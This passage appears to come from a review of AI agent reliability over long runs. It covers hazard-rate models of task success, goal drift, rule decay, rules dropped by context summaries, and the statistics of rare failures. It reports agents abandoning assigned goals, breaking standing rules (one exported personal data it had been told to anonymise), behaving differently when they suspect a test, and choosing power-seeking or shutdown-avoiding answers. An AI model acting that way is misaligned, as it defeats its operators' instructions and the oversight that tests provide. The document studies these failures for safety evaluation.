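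Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Ord, 2026). He dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate because the estimate of k was below 1 for every model, and he put the typical value at about 0.6.

The new shape makes a large difference at high success rates. The table compares three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes. METR's curve has a slope of 0.8, which is typical of recent models.

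| Curve | 80% success | 99% success | Chance of success at 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 6% |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 20% |
| METR's curve, slope 0.8 | 11 minutes | 12 seconds | 25% |

Under the Weibull curve, the task length for 99% success is 0.00086 times the length for 50% success. This factor is the constant-hazard factor, 0.0145, raised to the power 1/0.6. An agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would therefore succeed at 99% of tasks lasting about 3 seconds. For the same 50% task length, a falling hazard makes the agent better at very long tasks than a constant hazard would, and worse at very short ones.

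The data did not clearly favour the Weibull curve. Hamilton found that it fitted seven models better, while METR's curve fitted seven others better. Hamilton also pointed out that nobody can separate the length of these tasks from their difficulty, which turned out to be the main weakness of the argument.

### Easy and hard tasks in the same curve

METR's curve compares different tasks rather than following any one task from beginning to end. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, but half of the tasks of any length are easy for it, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes. On one-hour tasks, it completes 84% of the easy ones and 6% of the hard ones, or 45% overall. On two-hour tasks, it completes 71% and 0.4%, or 36% overall.

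The agent's hazard stays constant during each task, but these averages make it appear to fall. Read as a single process, they imply a 45% chance of surviving the first hour and then a 79% chance of surviving the second. The second figure is higher because nearly all of the agent's successes on longer tasks are on easy ones.

Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. In November 2026, Ruiqi Zhao proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that if a Weibull curve with shape 0.6 describes the whole collection of tasks, the shape within each task can be 0.6 or any higher number, given a suitable mixture of difficulties. The same is true of METR's curve and its slope β. With β = 0.8, a falling, constant or rising hazard within each task can produce the same curve, so no amount of data on single runs could distinguish them. When Zhao simulated tasks of varied difficulty, each with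 a constant hazard, the fitted Weibull shape was 0.53.

Hamilton's estimates are therefore compatible with a falling hazard but are not evidence for one. The low value for people is even harder to interpret, because it pools results from people of different ability as well as tasks of different difficulty.

### What repeated runs add

METR ran each agent several times on the same task, and these repeats contain information that the curve leaves out. Zhao supposes that a task has its own difficulty Z, and that an agent completes it with probability

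e^(−Z(t/s)^k)

Two independent runs both succeed with the square of this probability, e^(−2Z(t/s)^k). A single run would have the same chance on an equally difficult task that was 2^(1/k) times as long. Since this holds for every difficulty, it also holds for the average over all tasks:

chance that two runs both succeed at length t = chance that one run succeeds at length 2^(1/k) × t

If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed at both of two one-hour tasks as at one two-hour task. If k is 2, the equivalent single task lasts 85 minutes, because the later part of a long task is riskier than a fresh start. If k is 0.6, it lasts more than three hours.

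METR's figures for GPT-5 allow a rough calculation. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to the model's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved the mixed ones half the time, a single run succeeds 50% of the time and two runs on the same task both succeed 42% of the time. With the slope of about 1.1 that Zhao estimates for GPT-5 in the same data, single-run success falls to 42% at about 1.35 times the length. That is well short of twice the length and corresponds to 1/k ≈ 0.43, or a shape k of about 2.3.

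Other agents resemble GPT-5 in this respect. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, all of an agent's runs on a task had the same result. The expected figure would be about 60% if the runs were independent and METR's curve gave the right chance of success on each task.

Zhao applied the method to two public sets of METR's results, one with 170 tasks and one from early 2026 with 228. Clear evidence of a falling hazard would require a 95% interval for 1/k entirely above 1, and none of the more than 600 combinations of model and analysis gave one. This doesn't rule out a falling hazard, since many of the intervals include values above 1.

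The table gives 1/k with its 95% interval, using only pairs of runs that started in separate batches. For the leading models in the data, those with horizons of at least 100 minutes, many intervals were entirely below 1, which suggests that the risk of failure rises during a run.

| Model | Older data | Newer data |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.38 (0.20–0.76) | – |
| o3 | 0.39 (0.17–0.76) | 0.46 (0.21–0.88) |
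| GPT-5 | 0.30 (0.12–0.54) | 0.45 (0.23–0.82) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43 (0.16–0.79) | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.24 (0.03–0.61) | – |
| Claude 4 Opus | – | 0.67 (0.37–1.19) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 0.52 (0.27–0.97) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.57 (0.28–1.05) |

All five intervals in the older data and three of the five in the newer data are below 1. Zhao shows that, even without assuming a Weibull form, an interval below 1 is evidence against a hazard that is constant or falls throughout the run, but such an interval doesn't show that the hazard rises throughout the run.

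The separate batches matter because runs that start together may share a server fault and fail for reasons unrelated to the task. These shared failures make 1/k look too small, which biases the result towards a rising hazard. Using different batches removes this problem, but not shared causes of failure that persist across batches. Zhao calculates that a remaining correlation of 0.57 to 0.77 between runs would be enough to raise the leading models' estimates to 1 in the older data. In the newer data, 0.26 could be enough for one of them.

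The result also requires that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, that METR's decisions about which runs to repeat or exclude did not depend on the outcomes, and that METR's curve has the right form. The data can't confirm these assumptions. Zhao did not correct for testing many models, and the two sets share 155 tasks, so the newer one does not independently confirm the result.

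The source of the human times is another reason for caution. In the newer data, using all pairs of runs, nine of the ten leading models had intervals for 1/k below 1. When Zhao kept only the tasks that people had actually been timed on, none did. With only estimated times, none of the six models that could be tested did either. Fewer tasks give wider intervals, but the median 1/k across all tested models also rose, from 0.66 to 0.78 with timed tasks and 0.98 with estimated ones, so having fewer tasks is probably not the whole explanation. Random errors in the human times would push 1/k up and hide a rising hazard, but nobody has shown that they caused this difference.

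### Longer tasks may simply be harder

Even if these assumptions all hold, a k above 1 shows that the risk of failure rises during a run only if a one-hour task is like the first hour of a four-hour task. METR never observes the same task at two lengths, so its data can't be used to test this. If the two are not alike, a k above 1 might mean only that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs for it.

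Jacob Hilton proposed an account of this kind in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*. A four-hour project has more subtasks than a one-hour project, and its hardest subtask is also likely to be harder. In Hilton's simplified model, the task draws n random numbers and the agent draws m, and the agent succeeds if it has the highest number of all. Each of the m + n numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so

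chance of success = m/(m + n)

If n is proportional to the human time, this is METR's curve with a slope of exactly 1. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would then have a 99% horizon of 36 seconds. The agent fails because it can't do the hardest part, regardless of how long it has been working.

Hilton expected slopes slightly below 1, because errors in the human times would flatten the curve. The fitted slopes for AI models in METR's original data were reasonably close to this, ranging from 0.71 to 1.13. Later models fit less well. The three with the longest horizons in Zhao's analysis, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, had slopes of 0.6 to 0.7. Slopes that low would require noisier human times for long tasks or some other cause.

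Hilton acknowledges that the hardest-subtask model ignores failures on easier subtasks, just as Ord's constant-hazard model ignores agents' ability to recover from small errors. Ord replied that a more natural model would have the agent pass a series of subtasks of varying difficulty, with the constant hazard and the single hardest subtask as extreme cases. A hard subtask is the same in every run, so it would also help explain why METR's repeated runs so often have the same outcome.

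### How little the data show about 99% success

Much useful work needs an agent that succeeds far more than half of the time. For a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, about a working week, the 99% horizon would be 35 minutes under a constant hazard, 8 minutes under METR's curve with a slope of 0.8, and 2 minutes under a Weibull curve with shape 0.6. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would reach 40 hours after 22 months under the constant hazard and after about three years under the Weibull curve. Ord called these horizons "deeply uncertain" while arguing for a falling hazard.

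Settling the question would take much better tests. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon requires about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. This fits the rule of three, which says that 300 successes without a failure put the failure rate below about 1%. The share of broken or unfair tasks would have to be far below 1%, because if perfect agents scored only 98%, every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero. The tasks would also have to be very short, and short tasks are hard to design and to time people on.

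An agent's 80% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Jonas Moss explains in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) that this can refer to a task of average difficulty for its length or to a task chosen at random. Suppose an agent solves a typical one-hour task 80% of the time, but a quarter of one-hour tasks are harder and it solves only 10% of them, while another quarter are easier and it solves 99%. It then solves a random one-hour task 67% of the time, so its 80% horizon for random tasks is shorter than an hour. Moss found that the choice of definition changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

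Other analyses make such a large error in METR's figures less likely. METR (2026) studied its own assumptions and concluded that its 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% higher, though it could not rule out any increase from zero to 50%. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a model that also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. For the strongest systems, its curve was nearly the same as one very close to METR's.

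Nguyen and Fithian's model did change the estimates for weaker systems, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from about 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The model predicted results on tasks not used to fit it better than METR's curve did, at both the 50% and the 80% level. Nguyen and Fithian give no 99% horizon. They also warn that the relationship may bend again for tasks longer than those in their data, which went up to 30 hours, so a horizon of a working week is outside the range they studied.

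### An experiment that could decide

Zhao concludes that answering the question requires testing agents on the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs and planted errors. For example, researchers could run an agent many times on an eight-hour programming project whose results can be checked after one, two, four and eight hours. Of the runs still correct at four hours, the share that failed by eight hours would directly measure the hazard for that period, unaffected by differences between tasks.

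A higher failure rate after hour four could still mean that this part of the project is harder. To find out, researchers could give a fresh agent a correct copy of the work at hour four. If it fails as often from there as an agent that has been working since the start, the later part is harder. If it fails less often, the longer history is causing the extra failures. Researchers could also plant an error in some of the copies to measure how often agents repair a mistake and whether an unrepaired one leads to others.

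Such an experiment needs nearly 700 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 10% failure rate and a 15% one. METR normally does six runs per task.

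## Whether an agent's goals and safety rules hold over long runs

An agent can complete a long task and still break a rule. Suppose someone asks a coding agent to repair a program and change only certain files. The agent fails at the task if it never finds the fault, and it breaks a rule if it repairs the program by editing any other file. If a comment in the code leads it to abandon the repair and try to make the program faster instead, its goal has changed.

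Run length can affect these failures in different ways. A more capable agent completes more long tasks, but a longer run gives it more opportunities to break a rule. A rule can be lost from the agent's history while everything the task requires remains. Violations are also easier to miss than failed tasks, since the repaired program may pass every test even when the agent broke a rule.

### Drift from an assigned goal

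Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its instructed goal as a run goes on. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment fund. At each step, which represents one quarter, the agent reads the news and buys or sells stocks. Its instructions might tell it to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Some stocks suit that goal and others suit profit, so its trades show which goal it is following. If it puts 80% of its money into low-emission stocks when left alone and 60% during the test, its drift score is 0.2.

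In a 30-step test, the agent received emails and news articles that argued against its assigned goal. When the instructions only stated the goal, the four models' scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.93. Telling the agent to pursue only that goal and ignore the competing one nearly eliminated the drift.

A harder test required the agent to pursue profit temporarily and then return to low emissions without a reminder. All four models drifted more after a longer first phase, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. Its drift score for new investments never rose above zero in 240 runs, and it was only slightly slow to sell its old stocks in the hardest conditions.

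To find out why longer first phases did more harm, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower in almost every case, so input length alone doesn't explain the drift. They then restored the original messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of nonsense replies, which suggests that agents imitate their own past behaviour. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that copies nonsense also can't trade, so it gets the maximum drift score whether or not its goal has changed.

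Newer models were much more stable. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the 30-step test on GPT-4o mini and seven newer models, counting versions with and without reasoning as separate models. Only GPT-4o mini drifted beyond minor fluctuations.

The result changed when the newer models took over from a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to the assigned goal. In the test with a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini, which had run a 32-step first phase and ten further steps.

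Most of the others identified the right goal and put new money into the right stocks, but they didn't sell the old ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, but it could also be a failure to carry out the task. In a related test, clearer instructions about existing stocks were enough for GPT-5 mini to follow its goal consistently. The takeover also changes two things at once, because the new model inherits both a history of bad trades that it might imitate and a portfolio it would not have built itself.

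In another experiment, which did not use a second model, an agent pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers changed the goal in its original instructions without announcing it. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. They may have been imitating their own earlier behaviour, or they may not have noticed the change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models did so reliably.

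Inherited drift was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients first while messages urged them to prioritize by medical need. Only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after taking over from GPT-4o mini. The emergency room offers agents fewer choices than the investment fund, which may make recovery easier.

### Rules that weaken while still in view

An agent can keep its overall goal but stop following a particular rule. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 12 requests in a row. Each agent had a standing rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. In half of the experiments, the code contained comments that argued against the rule.

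GPT-5 mini showed the clearest change. It was instructed to skip a security check to save time, while the comments contained arguments for the check. The model followed the instruction at first, but by the ninth request it was breaking the instruction in all ten runs. The requests came in random order, so harder requests at the end can't explain the change. But the agent saw more of the comments as the run went on, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of run length from that of repeated persuasion.

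The agents mostly broke rules when doing so favoured security or privacy, and many of the other combinations produced almost no violations. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception, as comments about usefulness led it to export personal data it had been told to anonymise. GPT-5 mini and Grok also broke one rule more often over time, even without comments arguing against it. A second model checked those cases for deliberate violations and found none, so Saebo and colleagues suspect that the agents were failing to carry out the instruction.

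Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested whether models follow rules less over time even when nobody tries to persuade them to break the rules. In 4,416 trials, twelve models worked through a scripted debugging session. At the second turn they read a file with eight formatting rules, three of them requirements and five prohibitions. After 5 to 25 turns they had to write a long report, and a program checked it against the rules.

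Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It included a required incident number every time. Gamage concludes that models become less likely to obey prohibitions as turns accumulate but keep following requirements, and warns that important security rules, such as never revealing a password, are prohibitions.

The data support a narrower conclusion, since only four of the models have results for each rule separately and the decline comes mainly from the rule about bullet points. Mistral also used forbidden code blocks more often, but almost always obeyed the ban on first-person writing. Qwen 3.5 followed four of the five prohibitions at least 90% of the time, but often left out a required phrase at the end of its report. Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only 2 of 363 trials. GPT-4o mini broke at least one rule in every trial, even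 at turn 5, so its failures had little to do with length.

The model still had the rules in its context when it broke them. Gamage suggests that the accumulated text draws attention away from the rules. Self-conditioning could also contribute, because earlier bullet points would encourage more of them, while an earlier incident number gives the model a correct example to copy. Testing the models at turn 25 with an artificial history free of violations, much as researchers did with the running sums, would help separate these explanations.

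### Rules lost in a summary

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether an agent still follows its rules after the harness summarises its history. In one scenario, an office assistant learns early that it must never email anyone outside the company. It then works through a long series of harmless tasks, the harness summarises the history, and a user asks it to email an outsider. A program checks whether the agent's final action breaks the rule.

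The experiment covered nine rules and seven models, with 27 runs per model in each condition. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent took the forbidden action:

| Model | No rule given | Rule in full view | After a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
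| Gemini-3.5-flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |

Chen's evidence that the agents failed because they lost an instruction is much stronger than the other studies' evidence for their mechanisms, because Chen removed and restored the rule directly. GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary left it out. It never broke the rule when the same summary included it, or when it had a long, unsummarised history. These agents were following a user's request while the rule against it was missing from their context, rather than pursuing a new goal.

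GLM-5.1's good result in the table came from its summaries. When it continued from summaries written by DeepSeek's model, it broke the rule in 53% of runs. DeepSeek's model broke it in 93% of runs with its own summaries and in 13% with GLM-5.1's. Changing the model that writes the summaries may therefore change how safely an agent behaves, even if the agent's own model stays the same.

Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company policies, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Cutting summaries from 300 words to 15 raised violations from 7% to 28%. Repeated summarizing also increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds.

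A harness that knows which sentences are rules can fix this by keeping them out of the summary and reinserting them word for word afterwards. This took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero in all seven models. In a separate test, agents with this protection still completed 99% of permitted actions. Rules in the system message, which many harnesses never summarise, were also safe. But many rules reach an agent through a user's message or a stored note, and reinsertion can't protect a rule that nobody has stated explicitly.

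### What a clean test record shows

None of these studies was large enough to show that violations are rare. Most of the newer models in the investment fund showed no drift in ten runs, but if the runs are independent and the true rate is constant, that result is still consistent with a drift rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. The 240 runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet lower that limit to about 1.2%, but only for this simulation.

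Consider a much larger test, in which an agent completes 10,000 runs of 50 steps without a violation. That is 500,000 steps, so by the rule of three the violation rate is below about 6 per million steps. A run of 5,000 steps could then still contain a violation with a probability of

1 − e^(−5,000 × 0.000006) ≈ 3%

A company that starts 1,000 such runs a day could therefore have about 30 with a violation every day.

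This limit also assumes a constant hazard rate, which Zhao's analysis could not establish even for ordinary task failures. The rate can change when summaries drop rules. Suppose the harness writes its first summary at step 400 and writes ten over a 5,000-step run. If each has a 1% chance of dropping a rule, the agent will lose the rule in about 10% of runs. No number of 50-step tests would reveal the problem, because each test ends before the first summary.

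Testers could use the same 500,000 steps for 100 runs of 5,000 steps. If all 100 were clean, they could again put the chance of a violation in a full-length run below about 3%, this time without assuming anything about how the risk changes during the run. But 100 runs can cover at most 100 different tasks. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 clean runs, or 15 million steps.

Steps can also be a poor measure of exposure, because an agent can't send a forbidden email if nothing in the task gives it a reason to write one. If the 500,000 steps included only 1,000 opportunities to break the rule, seeing no violations would put the rate below 0.3% per opportunity. A long run with 20 opportunities could then have about a 6% chance of a violation. The counts of Waymo's school bus violations had the same weakness.

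### Why the driving statistics don't carry over directly

Most tests of agents take place in artificial settings before release, so, unlike Waymo's record, their results have to carry over to real use.

Repeated runs of the same task may add little evidence, because copies of a model share the same faults. Cars in a fleet also share faults, but they meet new traffic on every trip, whereas testers often run an agent on the same task many times. Suppose the 10,000 clean runs were 100 runs each of 100 tasks, and the agent either always or never breaks the rule on a given task. That gives only 100 independent results, so up to 3% of tasks could still cause a violation. If a 5,000-step job is like 100 such tasks in a row, the upper bound on its risk rises from 3% to about 95%, and the test provides almost no assurance.

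Users may also look for failures on purpose, while few drivers try to make a driverless car crash. If a forbidden request works once in 100,000 attempts, someone who tries 10,000 times has about a 10% chance of succeeding. Anyone who succeeds can share the wording. Against such users, the average failure rate over ordinary requests matters less than the failure rate for the worst request a determined user can find.

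Even honest users give a more capable agent longer jobs and access to more accounts, so last year's clean record may come from tasks that nobody assigns any more. Waymo faced the same problem when it moved onto new roads, but the makers of a general agent have much less control over what it is used for next.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Menon and colleagues saw explicit signs of this in some of their transcripts, and suggest that it may have affected which instructions the models followed. If an agent behaves better when it suspects a test, the test will underestimate how often it misbehaves in real use, and repeating the test will not correct the error.

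### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

The rule of three treats every clean run alike, although some may have come much closer to a violation than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) takes this difference into account. A model's answers to the same request vary, so the paper estimates, for each request, the probability p that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A request with p = 0.5% will usually look safe if testers try it once, but it is far more dangerous than one with p = 0.0001%.

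The method then extrapolates from the most dangerous requests in the test:

1. Estimate p for each of, say, 1,000 requests.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher.
4. Extend the line to find the score, and so the p, of the worst request in a much larger number.

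The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The line means that each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the most dangerous request in 100 has a p of 0.0045% and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a p of 0.67%. Then −log p has halved, from 10 to 5. If it continues to halve, the most dangerous of 10,000 requests will have a p of about 8%, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about 29%. A test that tried each of 1,000 requests once would probably have found no failures.

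Jones and colleagues first applied the method to requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Low forecasts are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

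The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If 72% of them were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. A developer could therefore use the method as a warning, but a low forecast does not prove safety.

The researchers also wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for an assistant and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points when no set of instructions in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a forecast is most useful. Multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to what an agent does with real tools.

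The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, and the later requests were of the same kind as those in the test. The method therefore deals with rarity but not with new tasks or with users who adapt to the model. It also hasn't been shown to work for long runs, where estimating p directly would require a great deal of computation. In one experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests. Doing the same with 5,000-step runs would take at least 5 billion steps. Sampling only the next action at selected points late in a run would require much less computation, but it would miss violations that take several steps to develop.

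### Measuring reliability apart from success

A single success rate hides much of what a user needs to know before leaving an agent unattended. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures in four groups:

- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result, takes similar steps and uses similar resources when it repeats a task.
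- Robustness is how much of its success remains when a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rewords the request.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how often it breaks a rule and how much harm that does.

The score for consistency of results on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. A consistent agent can therefore perform badly, but its user at least knows which tasks not to give it.

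Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks, running each task five times. Success rates rose greatly over that period, but overall reliability improved only a little. Models' stated confidence became more accurate, and the newest models broke fewer rules. Results remained inconsistent from run to run, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. The study didn't vary task length, so it can't show whether reliability declines during a long run.

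The overall reliability score leaves safety out, because an average can hide a rare disaster. The safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

with the worst violations counting as 1. An agent that wipes a customer database in 1% of its tasks would score 0.99, which looks excellent beside typical scores for consistency. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend treating safety as a separate requirement that an agent has to meet before anyone relies on it.

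A perfect safety score on a small benchmark is also weak evidence. The 26 customer service tasks give 130 runs per model, so a model with no violations could still have a true violation rate of up to 2.3%. If its behaviour on each task hardly varies between runs, the limit is closer to 11%. Showing that fewer than one run in 100,000 contains a violation would take about 300,000 independent runs without one, each as long and as varied as the work the agent will do.
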